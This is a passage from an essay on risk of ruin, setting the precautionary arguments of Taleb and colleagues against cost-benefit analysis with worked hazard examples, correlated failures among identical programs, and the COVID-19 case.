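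Even a small shared risk matters over a long period. Suppose most failures are independent, but 0.1 percentage points of the 2% hazard come from a flaw that makes all copies fail together. Replacement keeps the fleet growing at about 3% a round, but it has a 63% chance of disappearing within 1,000 rounds. The fleet is in effect a single agent with a hazard of 0.1%, and its owner again has to decide how bad its ruin would be. Identical programs probably share many flaws. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about farming a single crop over large areas, citing the nineteenth-century potato famine. They advise reducing total exposure when risks are correlated.

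The right view also depends on whose losses matter. An owner of 1,000 delivery robots can offset the loss of one robot with the earnings of another, but a patient who depends on one of 1,000 identical medical programs gains nothing when the other 999 patients recover. Baumann and colleagues cite medicine as a field where the main concern is the long-term performance of a single agent.

### Ruin beyond cost-benefit analysis

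Taleb and colleagues argue that decision makers should not weigh ruin against benefits. They apply this only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be reversed, such as human extinction. In their view, small amounts of nuclear power and ordinary vaccination call for normal risk management, while genetically modified crops call for strict precaution because they can spread uncontrollably.

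One of their arguments is that people who keep taking even a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin are certain to be ruined eventually. This is a good argument against judging each exposure alone, but not against cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst can compare whole policies and count every exposure.

They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But the harm depends on how long the system would otherwise have lasted. Under the idle policy, with its hazard of 0.1%, the agent survives for about 1,000 rounds on average. If each round is worth the same, the agent loses about 1,000 rounds of value if it is ruined today. A one-off additional risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore lowers its expected value by a tenth of a round, and a large enough benefit would justify it. If the agent took that risk in every round, its expected lifetime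 would fall to about 909 rounds, a loss of 9%.

The harm can be infinite if some policy makes the hazards shrink so fast that their sum is finite, since the agent then has a chance of surviving forever. The harm may also be infinite if the value of a round keeps growing. But in that case any delay in adopting the safer policy can also do infinite harm, because the agent might be ruined while it waits.

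A more general problem for the argument is that inaction also carries risk. *Precautions & nature*, an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each of these creates risks. In the three-policy example, the principle forbids idle as well as bold if any risk of ruin is unacceptable.

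Taleb and colleagues say the precautionary principle does not forbid crossing the road, because a person who crosses does not risk everyone else's life. LSE's *Risky Business* adds that the worst possible result is bad but limited. Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine by saying that hunger has safer remedies, such as using less American corn for fuel. They prefer to remove the source of a threat rather than add a new intervention, which might create a systemic risk of its own. They consider natural risks practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of variations a day for three billion years.

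These replies are strongest when a safe alternative exists, as it does for famine if the other remedies would work. Whether one exists is a question of fact, and there may be none when a threat is already present. The Earth's long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any observers would find such a record, however lucky their planet had been. This follows from Taleb and colleagues' remark that otherwise "we would not be here". The survival of life also does not show that humans are safe from natural disasters.

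Doing nothing was clearly dangerous during the COVID-19 pandemic. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a paper by Taleb and two colleagues, rejects the assumption that a disease costs little while measures against it are a burden. Once infections pass a certain level, hospitals fill up and other patients lose care, as happened in Lombardy and New York City in spring 2020. The paper also says traditional cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable. But its case for acting still compares the costs of acting and not acting, as a cost-benefit analysis that properly counted the costs of inaction would.

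The best remaining defence is that nobody knows the probabilities. *Risky Business* argues that people can't calculate anything if important variables are missing or have an extremely wide range. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* concedes that such estimates are inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but still recommends using approximate expected values to weigh the risks of action against those of inaction.

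Uncertainty about the odds can favour an option that looks riskier. Suppose the bold option has a constant hazard, equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9% per round, for an average of 2%. The agent's chance of surviving 100 rounds is then 46%, compared with 13% if the hazard is known to be 2%. Taleb and colleagues are right that wider swings in outcomes make ruin more likely, but uncertainty about a constant hazard can make long survival more likely.

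A rough estimate may also be enough for a decision. With k = 5, the agent should prefer cautious to bold whenever bold's hazard is above 1%, so cautious is the right choice even if expert estimates of that hazard range from 2% to 20%. The disagreement matters when the range includes the threshold, as it would if estimates ran from 0.01% to 20%. A designer who wants to be safe can then use the upper end, provided she does the same for the hazard of doing nothing.
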